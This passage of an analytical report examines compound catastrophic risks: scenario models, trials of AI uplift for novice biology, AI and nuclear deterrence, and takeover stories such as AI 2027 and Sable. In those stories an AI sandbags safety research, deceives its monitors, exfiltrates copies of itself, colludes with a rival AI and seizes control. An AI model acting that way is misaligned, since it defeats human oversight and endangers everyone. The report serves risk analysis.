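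### Putting the stories together

Undheim and Ahmad then combined the stories in four ways. They wrote a new narrative for each combination and ran the indicators again.

| Combination | Main events in order | The world around 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and synthetic biology | Joint boom in the 2020s, a leak in 2037 that AI makes much worse, a second leak in 2067 | Ecosystem almost wholly contaminated, drinking water only for a global elite |
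| Climate and AI | Economic contraction in the 2030s, drought in 2050, elites help AI into secure networks | Most major governments and global institutions collapse, population falls rapidly |
| Growth, climate and a governance crisis | Fusion boom, drought around 2050, mass migration, reactor disasters in 2071 | Only a few hundred isolated indigenous communities relatively intact |
| All five, the "monster" scenario | Leak in 2037, world war from 2055, mass migration, elites give AIs access to military and financial systems | Societal collapse by 2071, scattered indigenous communities relatively unscathed |

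These narratives are more interesting than the single-cause ones because they connect their causes. The climate and AI narrative gives a plausible example of lost capacity. Governments busy with one disaster after another would have little money or attention left for the next danger, and might neglect the security of their own infrastructure. In the AI and synthetic biology narrative, AI turns a containable leak into an uncontrollable one. But it covers this link in a single sentence, with the claim that AI had made the process "exponential", and gives no detail that a doubtful reader could examine.

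The scenarios repeatedly include dangers outside the combination they are meant to describe. Climate change causes much of the damage in the AI and synthetic biology scenario, although it is not officially part of that combination, so the scenario has three causes instead of two. The length of the scenarios also creates many chances for contradiction. In the climate and AI scenario, AI research stalls because it uses too much energy, but in the next paragraph quantum supercomputers benefit from exponential breakthroughs in AI.

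The monster scenario comes closest in the study to combining all the causes, but its narrative leaves out nuclear weapons and nanotechnology. Its armies fight with AI weapons and cyberattacks, without the nuclear exchange that was in the original war story. In the combined scenarios, nanotechnology appears only as one of several fields behind an economic boom. When AI gains power in these scenarios, it does so because elites collude with it, unlike in scenarios where an AI directs the other technologies for its own ends.

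Undheim and Ahmad grouped the indicators into an index for each area of society, giving more weight to the more important indicators. For combinations, they changed the rules so that a shock reverses growth instead of slowing it, and the indices can hardly rebound before 2075. In the monster scenario, they also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much these changes matter. It covers 25 years, with output starting at 100. For illustration, it uses a reversed rate as large as the slowed one.

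| Rule | Growth per year | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 3.5% | 236 |
| One high shock, growth halved | 1.75% | 154 |
| Combination, growth reversed | −1.75% | 64 |
| Monster scenario, decline multiplied by 1.3 | −2.275% | 56 |

After one shock, the world ends up 50% richer than it started, but after a combination of shocks it loses more than a third of its output. Almost all of the difference comes from changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and the multiplier for the monster scenario adds little.

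### What the results depend on

Undheim and Ahmad report that the world recovers within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event. If several catastrophes strike in quick succession around 2050, the world may show no visible recovery by 2075. They say that, with a modest interaction effect, three to five catastrophes at once put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone.

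Undheim and Ahmad use "interaction effect" to mean that two catastrophes together do more damage than the sum of the two apart. This effect is central to any argument for studying combinations, but their study doesn't test it. They built the interaction into the model, partly through the reversed growth rates and partly through the multiplier, and then observed its consequences. At one point they refer to "measured interaction effects", but elsewhere they acknowledge that the results depended somewhat on their own assessment of how strongly each area cascades. To measure an interaction, they would have needed past cases in which two disasters overlapped and comparable cases in which the disasters did not overlap.

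In the single scenarios, runaway AI produces enormous economic growth, and output under synthetic biology stays at or above its normal path. When the two are combined, a huge boom is followed by an even steeper decline. Neither damages the economy on its own, at least as the model measures it, so this decline can occur only because the model applies a different rule to combinations.

The paper also gives several answers to its own question. The figure is three to five catastrophes in the abstract and two or more in the conclusion. A passage in between states that severe effects began only at five to seven, when two catastrophes together did twice the damage of one. These figures are less contradictory than they look, because they depend on different assumptions. If it takes five to seven catastrophes to prevent recovery when their damage merely adds up, then half as many, or about three or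 four, are enough when each does twice the damage it would do alone. That is close to the figure in the abstract. A planner who assumed a still stronger interaction would get two.

Based on the lowest number, Undheim and Ahmad drop their expectation that it would take a great many hazards to threaten extinction. They should have kept that possibility open, because their own model roughly supports it when the hazards don't interact. They are right to leave open whether such catastrophes are exceedingly rare, since the model contains no probabilities and can't be used to estimate how often three to five catastrophes would occur within a few years of each other. The narratives only suggest what might connect them, such as a war over scarce materials.

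The emphasis on the middle of the century may be partly due to the model ending in 2075. A catastrophe in 2050 has 25 years to compound before then, while one in 2070 has only five. If the world began to recover in 2080, the model would not show it. Twenty-five years is long compared with past depressions but short for a species. Roman Europe took far longer to recover from its collapse, so the same test would have counted that collapse as a permanent loss.

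Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They concede that their main finding is trivial on the surface, since more calamities obviously make things worse. They note that some of their growth rates are unrealistic, and that they did not trace the individual chains by which one disaster would lead to another. They want later researchers to use 10 to 1,000 times as many indicators. More indicators would not fix the main problem, however, because even with 19,000 curves, the same rule for combining them would still determine the result.

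### Output is not survival

The other, more basic limitation is that the study has 19 indicators but models the effect of all the shocks only on economic growth and decline, as Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge. Because they did not model deaths, a path "towards humanity's extinction" can only mean a long fall in output. They recommend that others model deaths.

Economic output can fall without mortality rising. A 2009 study by José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux, which Undheim and Ahmad consulted on the Great Depression, found that life expectancy in the United States rose during the worst years of the slump. A catastrophe that destroyed harvests would kill people through hunger, but the size of the economy would still be a poor guide to how many went hungry.

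The error can also go in the opposite direction. In the synthetic biology scenario, output stays at or above its normal path while engineered compounds poison the water, because Undheim and Ahmad assume that the new industry creates more wealth than the damage costs. They set aside the long-term ecological effects. In the original narrative, the same events cause the Earth's living systems to collapse. They remark that the story's extinction scenario might look neutral or even positive "when looking purely at the economic logic". This should have worried them more, because it means their measure can miss what they set out to study.

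The narrative and the model in Climate Cataclysm also contradict each other. In the narrative, four-fifths of the world's population has died by 2075, but in the model the economy has recovered by then. Even if output had only returned to its 2025 level, each survivor would have to produce five times as much as a person does today, on a planet without enough clean water or food.

Their historical examples are the Maya, Rome, the British Empire and Nazi Germany, which they say fell through a combination of many causes. Historians would mostly agree. But these were the ends of states and empires, and Britain's population was growing while its empire ended. The examples are evidence that political orders fall for several reasons at once, which is a much weaker claim than that several causes could end humanity.

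Undheim and Ahmad say that even the monster scenario does not end in human extinction. After societies collapse and the wars end, scattered communities carry on much as before. Tonn and MacGregor's scenario also leaves survivors after a rapid collapse, but they die out after centuries of decline followed by a change in the global environment.

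## How can one technology make another more dangerous?

The Stanford scenarios assume that AI can make a biological accident far worse. Experiments with hundreds of volunteers have begun to test how much power AI gives people over biology. There is much less evidence about the other five pairs of technologies, and hardly any about some of them.

The table lists the main links that writers have proposed. Each arrow points from the technology that helps to the one it would change. A link is "observed" if someone has measured the effect or built the result. It is "inferred" if the parts exist and there is a reasonable argument that they would work together. It is "conjecture" if it depends on a technology that does not exist, or if nobody has worked out how it would operate.

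| Direction | Proposed link | Status | Main counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI → biology | Helps untrained people with biological work on a computer | Observed | Most of the difficulty may lie in the laboratory |
| AI → biology | Helps untrained people do the laboratory work | Inferred | The largest trial found no significant effect |
| AI → biology | Speeds up vaccine research and detection, which lowers the danger | Observed for research, inferred for detection | Defences take time to test and deploy |
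| AI → nuclear weapons | Makes a mistaken or hasty launch more likely | Inferred | Humans still decide whether to launch |
| AI → nuclear weapons | Exposes the forces a state keeps for retaliation | Inferred | An attacker would have to find nearly all of them |
| AI → nanotechnology | Designs molecular parts | Observed for proteins, conjecture for assemblers | Designing a part is much easier than building a factory |
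| Biology → nanotechnology | Supplies materials and methods | Observed for simple structures, conjecture for assemblers | Biological parts mostly work in water |
| Nanotechnology → nuclear weapons | Builds large arsenals quickly | Conjecture | Assemblers could not make the nuclear material |
| Biology and nuclear weapons | No developed proposal | Conjecture | The two are closer to being substitutes |

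### AI and biology on a computer

Early controlled studies found little effect, including two described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, access to GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and the difference could have been due to chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and those written without one.

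Newer models are much better at answering questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Language models also help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chan et al., 2026), people with little biological training worked on eight sets of tasks on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

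But people don't make full use of a model's abilities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts scored 22 per cent on average and novices with AI scored 28. The latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices may have used older models, which would explain part of the gap, but they may also have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

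A better answer to one question does not make a whole plan workable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) assesses whole plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers, from Amazon and a consultancy, recruited 527 non-experts. One group planned with a search engine, another with an unreleased Amazon model, and a third without the model before revising their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

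Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The model produced no such improvement in biological or nuclear plans, but it did in radiological ones, which involve spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Such an attack could contaminate part of a city but would not cause a global catastrophe. Amazon then retrained the model and reported that it no longer crossed the threshold.

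This is reassuring, but the standard was so demanding that a smaller but real effect, or one that appeared only in new plans, would not have counted. The grades are also expert guesses about what would have happened, because nobody carried out the plans.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

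Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to show that either group did better.

Almost everyone had expected more people to succeed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and people with strong forecasting records, who predicted 12 and 27 per cent respectively. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

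Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have somewhat reduced the participants' chance of success or more than doubled it, but it probably did not increase it fivefold. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend without a significant advantage, which seems right.

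### Newer models and better users

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and their mistakes affected the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to examine one choice that needed only a computer and no manual skill. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far had chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to succeed in the laboratory, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

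The notebooks, however, showed that only 29 people had begun the hands-on work with choices that could have succeeded, so the success rate at that stage was as high as 41 per cent instead of 21. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than this figure suggests. Even so, wrong advice from the models caused some of the failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find a larger effect, but nobody has yet published a laboratory trial with such models.

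The trial also provides little evidence about people who already know some biology. A novice may not notice that an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. Chan and colleagues think that someone with basic university training may gain more than a complete beginner, while a specialist would mostly gain speed and breadth. State programmes already have experts, so they would probably gain proportionally less, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a large improvement in an amateur's abilities.

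Success in the trial was also easier than it would be for a criminal because the laboratory was already equipped, the materials were in stock, and the participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, stresses that many steps must succeed in sequence. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is below 1 per cent, and help with a few steps would barely change that.

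The same multiplication becomes less comforting if AI helps with every step. Suppose AI makes success 1.42 times as likely at each step it helps with, as the trial estimated. If it helps with two of the seven steps, the chance of completing the project rises from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. If it helps with all seven, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. These are not estimates for any real weapon, since the 50 per cent chance of success at each step is invented and the 1.42 is very uncertain. But they show why Olvera and more worried writers can agree about individual tasks and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about how many steps AI will eventually help with.

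### Machines that design and machines that do

Robots could help with the physical steps. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Another system grew cells about as well as people did by hand. If such equipment becomes common, attackers will need less manual skill, but they will still need access to the equipment and the ability to recognise when an experiment has failed.

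Judgement remains a weak point for AI agents. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and often needed only a one-sentence hint to show that they had the relevant knowledge. But an agent that needs hints from an expert is much less useful to someone who doesn't know one. The test comes from a start-up, has only 20 tasks, and treats the laboratory's actual decision as correct, so a reasonable alternative might lose marks.

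Specialised models can also design biological molecules. Researchers used two of them to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Chan and colleagues know of no published study confirming that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. A virus that infects bacteria is very different from one that spreads between people and makes them ill, and a novel sequence may not function at all.

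Safeguards for these models are uneven. In one survey of biological AI tools, which Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5 per cent of the tools the researchers classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The developers of one genome model made it harder to misuse by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability.

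These dangers arise only if someone wants to cause a catastrophe. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will supply it. If he is right that a lack of skill holds these people back, even moderate help could be dangerous, but it would change much less if very few people have the intention or if they prefer simpler weapons.

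### How developers classify the risk

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out does not mean that the companies had seen a novice succeed.

Amazon and Reflection reached more reassuring conclusions in 2026, but they used different tests. Amazon found no material help with biological plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing the company's new model with an existing one, Kimi K3. Participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

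That is more than the trial can support. The report itself mentions the small sample and a significant outlier, so the safer conclusion is that the trial was inconclusive. The comparison with Kimi K3 can only show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from a model people can already use. That is useful for a company deciding on a release, but similar results wouldn't show that Beam is safe, because two equally dangerous models would also get similar results.

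One company may act on the possibility of harm while another waits for a measured effect, so comparing these classifications can't show whether the danger rose or fell between 2025 and 2026. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, which would be better evidence than another set of written plans.

### AI on the side of defence

AI can also make biology less dangerous. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues also describe a model that helped researchers stabilise a protein from an influenza virus.

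Governments have started to pay for this kind of work. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to help discover medicines and vaccines, and will also work on preventing misuse. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

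AI can help defend against biological threats as well as create them, so counting only the harm overstates the danger, but the two effects need not cancel out. AI can shorten vaccine design to days without shortening the months it takes to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, whereas an attacker does not need regulatory approval. On the other hand, a detection system can protect against many pathogens at once, including natural ones. The balance will depend heavily on whether governments build these defences before they need them.

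### AI and existing nuclear arsenals

AI is unlikely to enable a small group to acquire nuclear weapons, because the main obstacle is scarce nuclear material, which a chatbot can't supply. Gupta and colleagues found that AI gave no meaningful help with nuclear plans, though their scenario involved smuggling rather than making a bomb. Most of the concern is about weapons that states already have.

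Maas, Matteucci and Cooke rate the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as considerably more dangerous than swarms of autonomous drones. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions, a much lower threshold than a tenth of humanity. Even so, they think drone swarms are unlikely to reach it soon, because states would need enormous numbers of them and existing weapons of mass destruction are cheaper for the purpose. AI could increase the nuclear danger without adding any destructive power, by making someone more likely to use the weapons that already exist.

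AI would make nuclear weapons easier to use by mistake rather than easier to build, so it is an enabling link only in a loose sense. One way this could happen is through early-warning systems. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system misclassified sunlight on clouds as American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Better software might have avoided this error, which is an argument for using AI. But no country has data from a nuclear missile attack, so developers must train and test such a system on simulations. After years of correct answers, officers might come to trust the system and follow it when it is wrong.

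AI could also advise leaders during a crisis. Maas and colleagues note that militaries have been interested in using computers to manage nuclear command since the Cold War, and that current AI systems can fail unexpectedly or be deliberately manipulated. They expected most early military uses of AI to be in logistics and training, away from the battlefield. Their chapter predates today's language models, which are much easier to use as advisers.

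*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by leading AI models in simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) examines models' tendencies in scenarios that involve escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Sophisticated reasoning does not necessarily make a model safer, because it can lead to a first strike. But these simulations are weak evidence about the probability of war, because the models face no real losses and their choices may change with the wording of the prompt. The simulations are more useful as a warning to any government that plans to rely on such models for advice.

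### Forces that have to stay hidden

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate. A state that could lose all its weapons in a surprise attack might launch them early in a crisis, so the major powers keep some on submarines or mobile launchers that are hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* warns that AI could weaken deterrence by improving surveillance. It also lists cyberattacks on arsenals and AI-generated disinformation as possible causes of escalation. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, gives no evidence of how large these dangers are.

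The surveillance argument is plausible, because AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of sensor data. But the attacker's task is extremely difficult. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The rival has only about a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten, and a single missed submarine could destroy many cities. The defender can also use AI to plan quieter routes or design better decoys.

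Fear of a technology can destabilise a crisis even when the technology doesn't work. A government that wrongly believes its rival can detect its submarines has the same reason to launch early as one that is right. It can't easily check, since its rival will keep any success secret. This makes the link between the technologies hard to dismiss or measure.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The second statement is important because it includes China, but it covers only the decision itself. A leader who has ten minutes to decide and sees only what an AI system has selected would still formally be in control. Both commitments are political statements that outsiders cannot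 verify. Maas and colleagues found that most states developing military AI had not agreed to firm limits on its use.

### Nanotechnology and the size of arsenals

In *The Dangerous Future of the Nuclear War*, Turchin claims that advanced nanotechnology would let states build large nuclear arsenals quickly. He assumes that exponential growth in AI and nanotechnology will carry over to nuclear technology, but concedes that such growth is so far visible only in civilian nuclear work.

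In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), the physicist Mark Gubrud had already explained why molecular manufacturing might create the incentives to race and strike first that Bostrom mentioned. If factories could build more factories, a small lead could become overwhelming before the other side had time to respond. Arms control would also become harder. Inspectors can monitor arsenals partly because states need years to enlarge them, and a treaty limiting warheads would be much less useful if a state could make thousands in a month.

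The claim about warheads faces a basic physical objection. Molecular manufacturing would arrange atoms, which does not turn one element into another, so a state would still need nuclear material from mines, reactors and enrichment plants. Assemblers might make those plants cheaper, but building and running them would be slower and more visible than printing an arsenal. Nobody has built an assembler, so there is no evidence about how much cheaper the plants would be.

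Turchin himself lists further objections. Drones and precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones for many purposes, and if advanced AI or nanotechnology arrives very soon, there may be no time for new nuclear weapons to matter. The second objection is a problem for scenarios that combine all four technologies, because a state with working molecular manufacturing could build so many other weapons that it might not bother with more nuclear ones. Turchin replies to the first that states value nuclear weapons as the ultimate symbol of military power, but this explains why they would keep their weapons better than why they would build many more.

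### The pairs with little evidence

Protein design is still the best evidence for a link from AI to nanotechnology. Chan and colleagues describe recent work in which an AI system designed proteins that bound to their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. No comparable result supports the further claim that AI will lead to assemblers. An AI doing that research would have to choose and interpret a long series of experiments on machines that don't yet exist, and the LabBench scores suggest that choosing experiments is still difficult for AI even in established fields. In the opposite direction, Drexler's hope that assemblers would build vastly better computers is also conjecture, because there are no assemblers yet to test it with.

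Biology and nanotechnology contribute to each other in more modest ways. Nanotechnologists use DNA as a building material, and ordinary nanotechnology has already made people safer, since the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 use tiny fatty particles to protect the mRNA.

Biology, rather than nanotechnology, may produce the closest thing to Drexler's tough artificial "bacteria." Scientists have warned about mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Chan and colleagues explain that such organisms might evade immune systems and spread if they escaped. Nobody has made one, but if somebody did, it would fulfil part of Drexler's warning without an assembler. A planner would then have to avoid counting it as both a biotechnology risk and a nanotechnology risk.

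There is hardly any enabling link between biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Progress in genetics does little to make nuclear war more likely, and better warheads don't help virologists with their work. Turchin even suggests that biological weapons could be a cheap replacement for very large nuclear ones, in which case progress in one would reduce demand for the other. A triggering link, in which nuclear war leads to an epidemic, is more plausible.

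## What happens in scenarios where AI directs the other technologies?

In most of the links described so far, people use AI to do something dangerous. In the most common modern triple scenario, the AI itself is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people who built it. It uses biotechnology, robots, nanotechnology or existing weapons to remove anyone who might stop it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats weapons made with AI's help and the loss of human control as two separate routes to extinction. The triple scenario combines them, because an AI that has escaped human control makes the weapons itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models weapons and sudden loss of control as separate chains of steps, so that planners can see where to intervene in each. A scenario that includes both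 chains gives people more chances to interrupt it, but only if they still have some control when the second chain begins.

### Yudkowsky's fast route to nanotechnology

AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) described an influential early version in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. His AI starts as software without a body. It designs biological molecules, uses payment or deception to get someone to make them, and uses the products to build better and better molecular machines. This is roughly Drexler's path from proteins to assemblers, but Yudkowsky thought a fast enough mind might complete it in about a week. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

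In this scenario, the AI kills people because it has other uses for the atoms in their bodies, and it doesn't need to hate them to do so. Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI with the same nanotechnology could solve almost any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or thinking creatively. The outcome therefore depends on the AI's goals, which developers have to get right before it becomes powerful. After that, the people it approaches could still refuse to help, but it needs only one who is willing or gullible.

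The timetable is the weakest part of the story. Fast thinking doesn't make a chemical reaction finish sooner, and a week leaves little time for failed experiments. In the forum post *For FAI*, a writer who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living doubts that a lack of intelligence is the only obstacle, and compares the task to making chosen Lego structures by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, say manufacturing with atomic precision may not be feasible at all.

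Yudkowsky's one-week estimate starts when a fast AI can solve protein folding. AlphaFold went a long way towards solving it in 2020, but no molecular assembler followed. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that does not pursue goals, but it suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle to building an assembler.

### A slower story from the same author

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book tells a story about an AI called Sable, presented as one possible course of events and not as a forecast. Sable hides its intentions from the company that trained it, gets copies of itself out of the company's control and works through people who don't know what they are serving. It then releases an engineered disease that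 leaves many survivors, who come to depend on AI for treatments and for the work that sick people can no longer do. Sable becomes intelligent enough to develop the molecular technology that lets it do without humans only after this.

This version is more believable than the 2008 one because the AI can make mistakes, wait for results and rely on human labour until it can replace it. People also have much longer to discover the AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to use that time well. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

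Even this slower story is fast compared with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence little by little. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* contrasts that process with the book and *AI 2027*, where a rogue AI could cause extinction "quite quickly".

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these scenarios. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and everyone dies in the second.

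A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI to speed up AI research. By autumn 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does this research better than any human. Its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, so its goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats its written rules as an obstacle. An older AI that monitors Agent-4 finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its workings, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

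Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice and ordinary office politics. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

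People survive for another two and a half years. The American and Chinese AIs each tell their own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both governments give AI control of new robot factories. In 2029 the AIs negotiate a peace that is secretly a bargain between themselves, and a joint successor replaces them. In mid-2030 the successor kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

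This scenario combines AI, biotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons appear mainly as part of the scare that drives the arms race. Robots and factories play the role that the assembler played in 2008. The closest parallel to Drexler's "bacteria" is the hypothetical artificial algae in a side note on how fast a robot economy might eventually grow, which double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months.

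The robot build-up is hard to reconcile with the scenario's dates. The factories produce a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If output doubled every year, they would add about 32 million by mid-2030, or one for every 250 people. Growth in the scenario is faster than this, but it would have to be far faster for the robot economy to fill its zones and "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030.

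Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider their forecasts up to 2026 much better grounded than their later ones, and say that AI abilities could plausibly grow about five times faster or slower during 2027 than they forecast. They compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

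| Scenario | What the AI must be able to do | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | Think extremely fast, design molecular machines that work almost at once, recruit a helper | While developers are setting its goals, or when it asks someone to make something |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book | Hide its aims, run copies of itself in secret, direct people, engineer a disease, later invent molecular technology | During training, when copies escape, when survivors hand it more work |
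| *AI 2027* | Outdo human AI researchers, deceive its monitors, win over officials, run factories and armies, make biological weapons | At the committee's vote, the treaty offer, the military deployment and the robot build-up |

People have more chances to stop the AI in the later stories. In *AI 2027* they miss nearly all of them because they fear losing to China, so several decisions might change together if that fear eased. The committee would have tied if one member had switched sides, and the scenario's slowdown ending starts from the same vote.

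The race may also have more competitors than assumed. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. More competitors would increase the pressure to hurry. There would also be more AI systems that might expose a misaligned one, unless those systems made a deal with it, as the Chinese AI does in *AI 2027*.

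### Could defenders stop the biological attack?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the final step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives AI "superpowers" to only one side, and argues that extinction by biological weapons is far from certain if the defenders have those powers too. He has a point, because medicine in the same scenario has cures for most diseases by 2029, and it is odd that nobody has used the same progress to prepare for a new epidemic.

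In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replies that Buterin wants individuals to have loyal AI running on their own machines, but in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal. Any AI that defenders relied on might therefore side with the attacker. Physical protection such as air filters would be less vulnerable because a filter can't choose to help the attacker, although people would still have to trust whoever designed and made it.

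Even if the biological attack failed, the AI would still run the armies, the factories and most of the media, and everyone in the story knows it could overpower them. Better biological defences could prevent the extinction and still leave the AI in control. They would help more in a scenario like Sable's, where the disease comes before the AI has taken over.

### RAND's three cases

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They started with the weapons instead of the takeover, examining nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They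 did not count a collapse of society, however severe, as extinction.

RAND could find no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. RAND considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear attack: a government could include AI in its decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI could gain unauthorised control. But even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too scattered. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

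Pathogens were harder to rule out as an extinction threat. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. As quoted in The Sociable, the report could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

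The third case, malicious geoengineering, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly plastic output could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report therefore accepts this as a true extinction threat, but describes AI's contribution as unclear. A project of that size would also be hard to hide.

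From these cases the team identified four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
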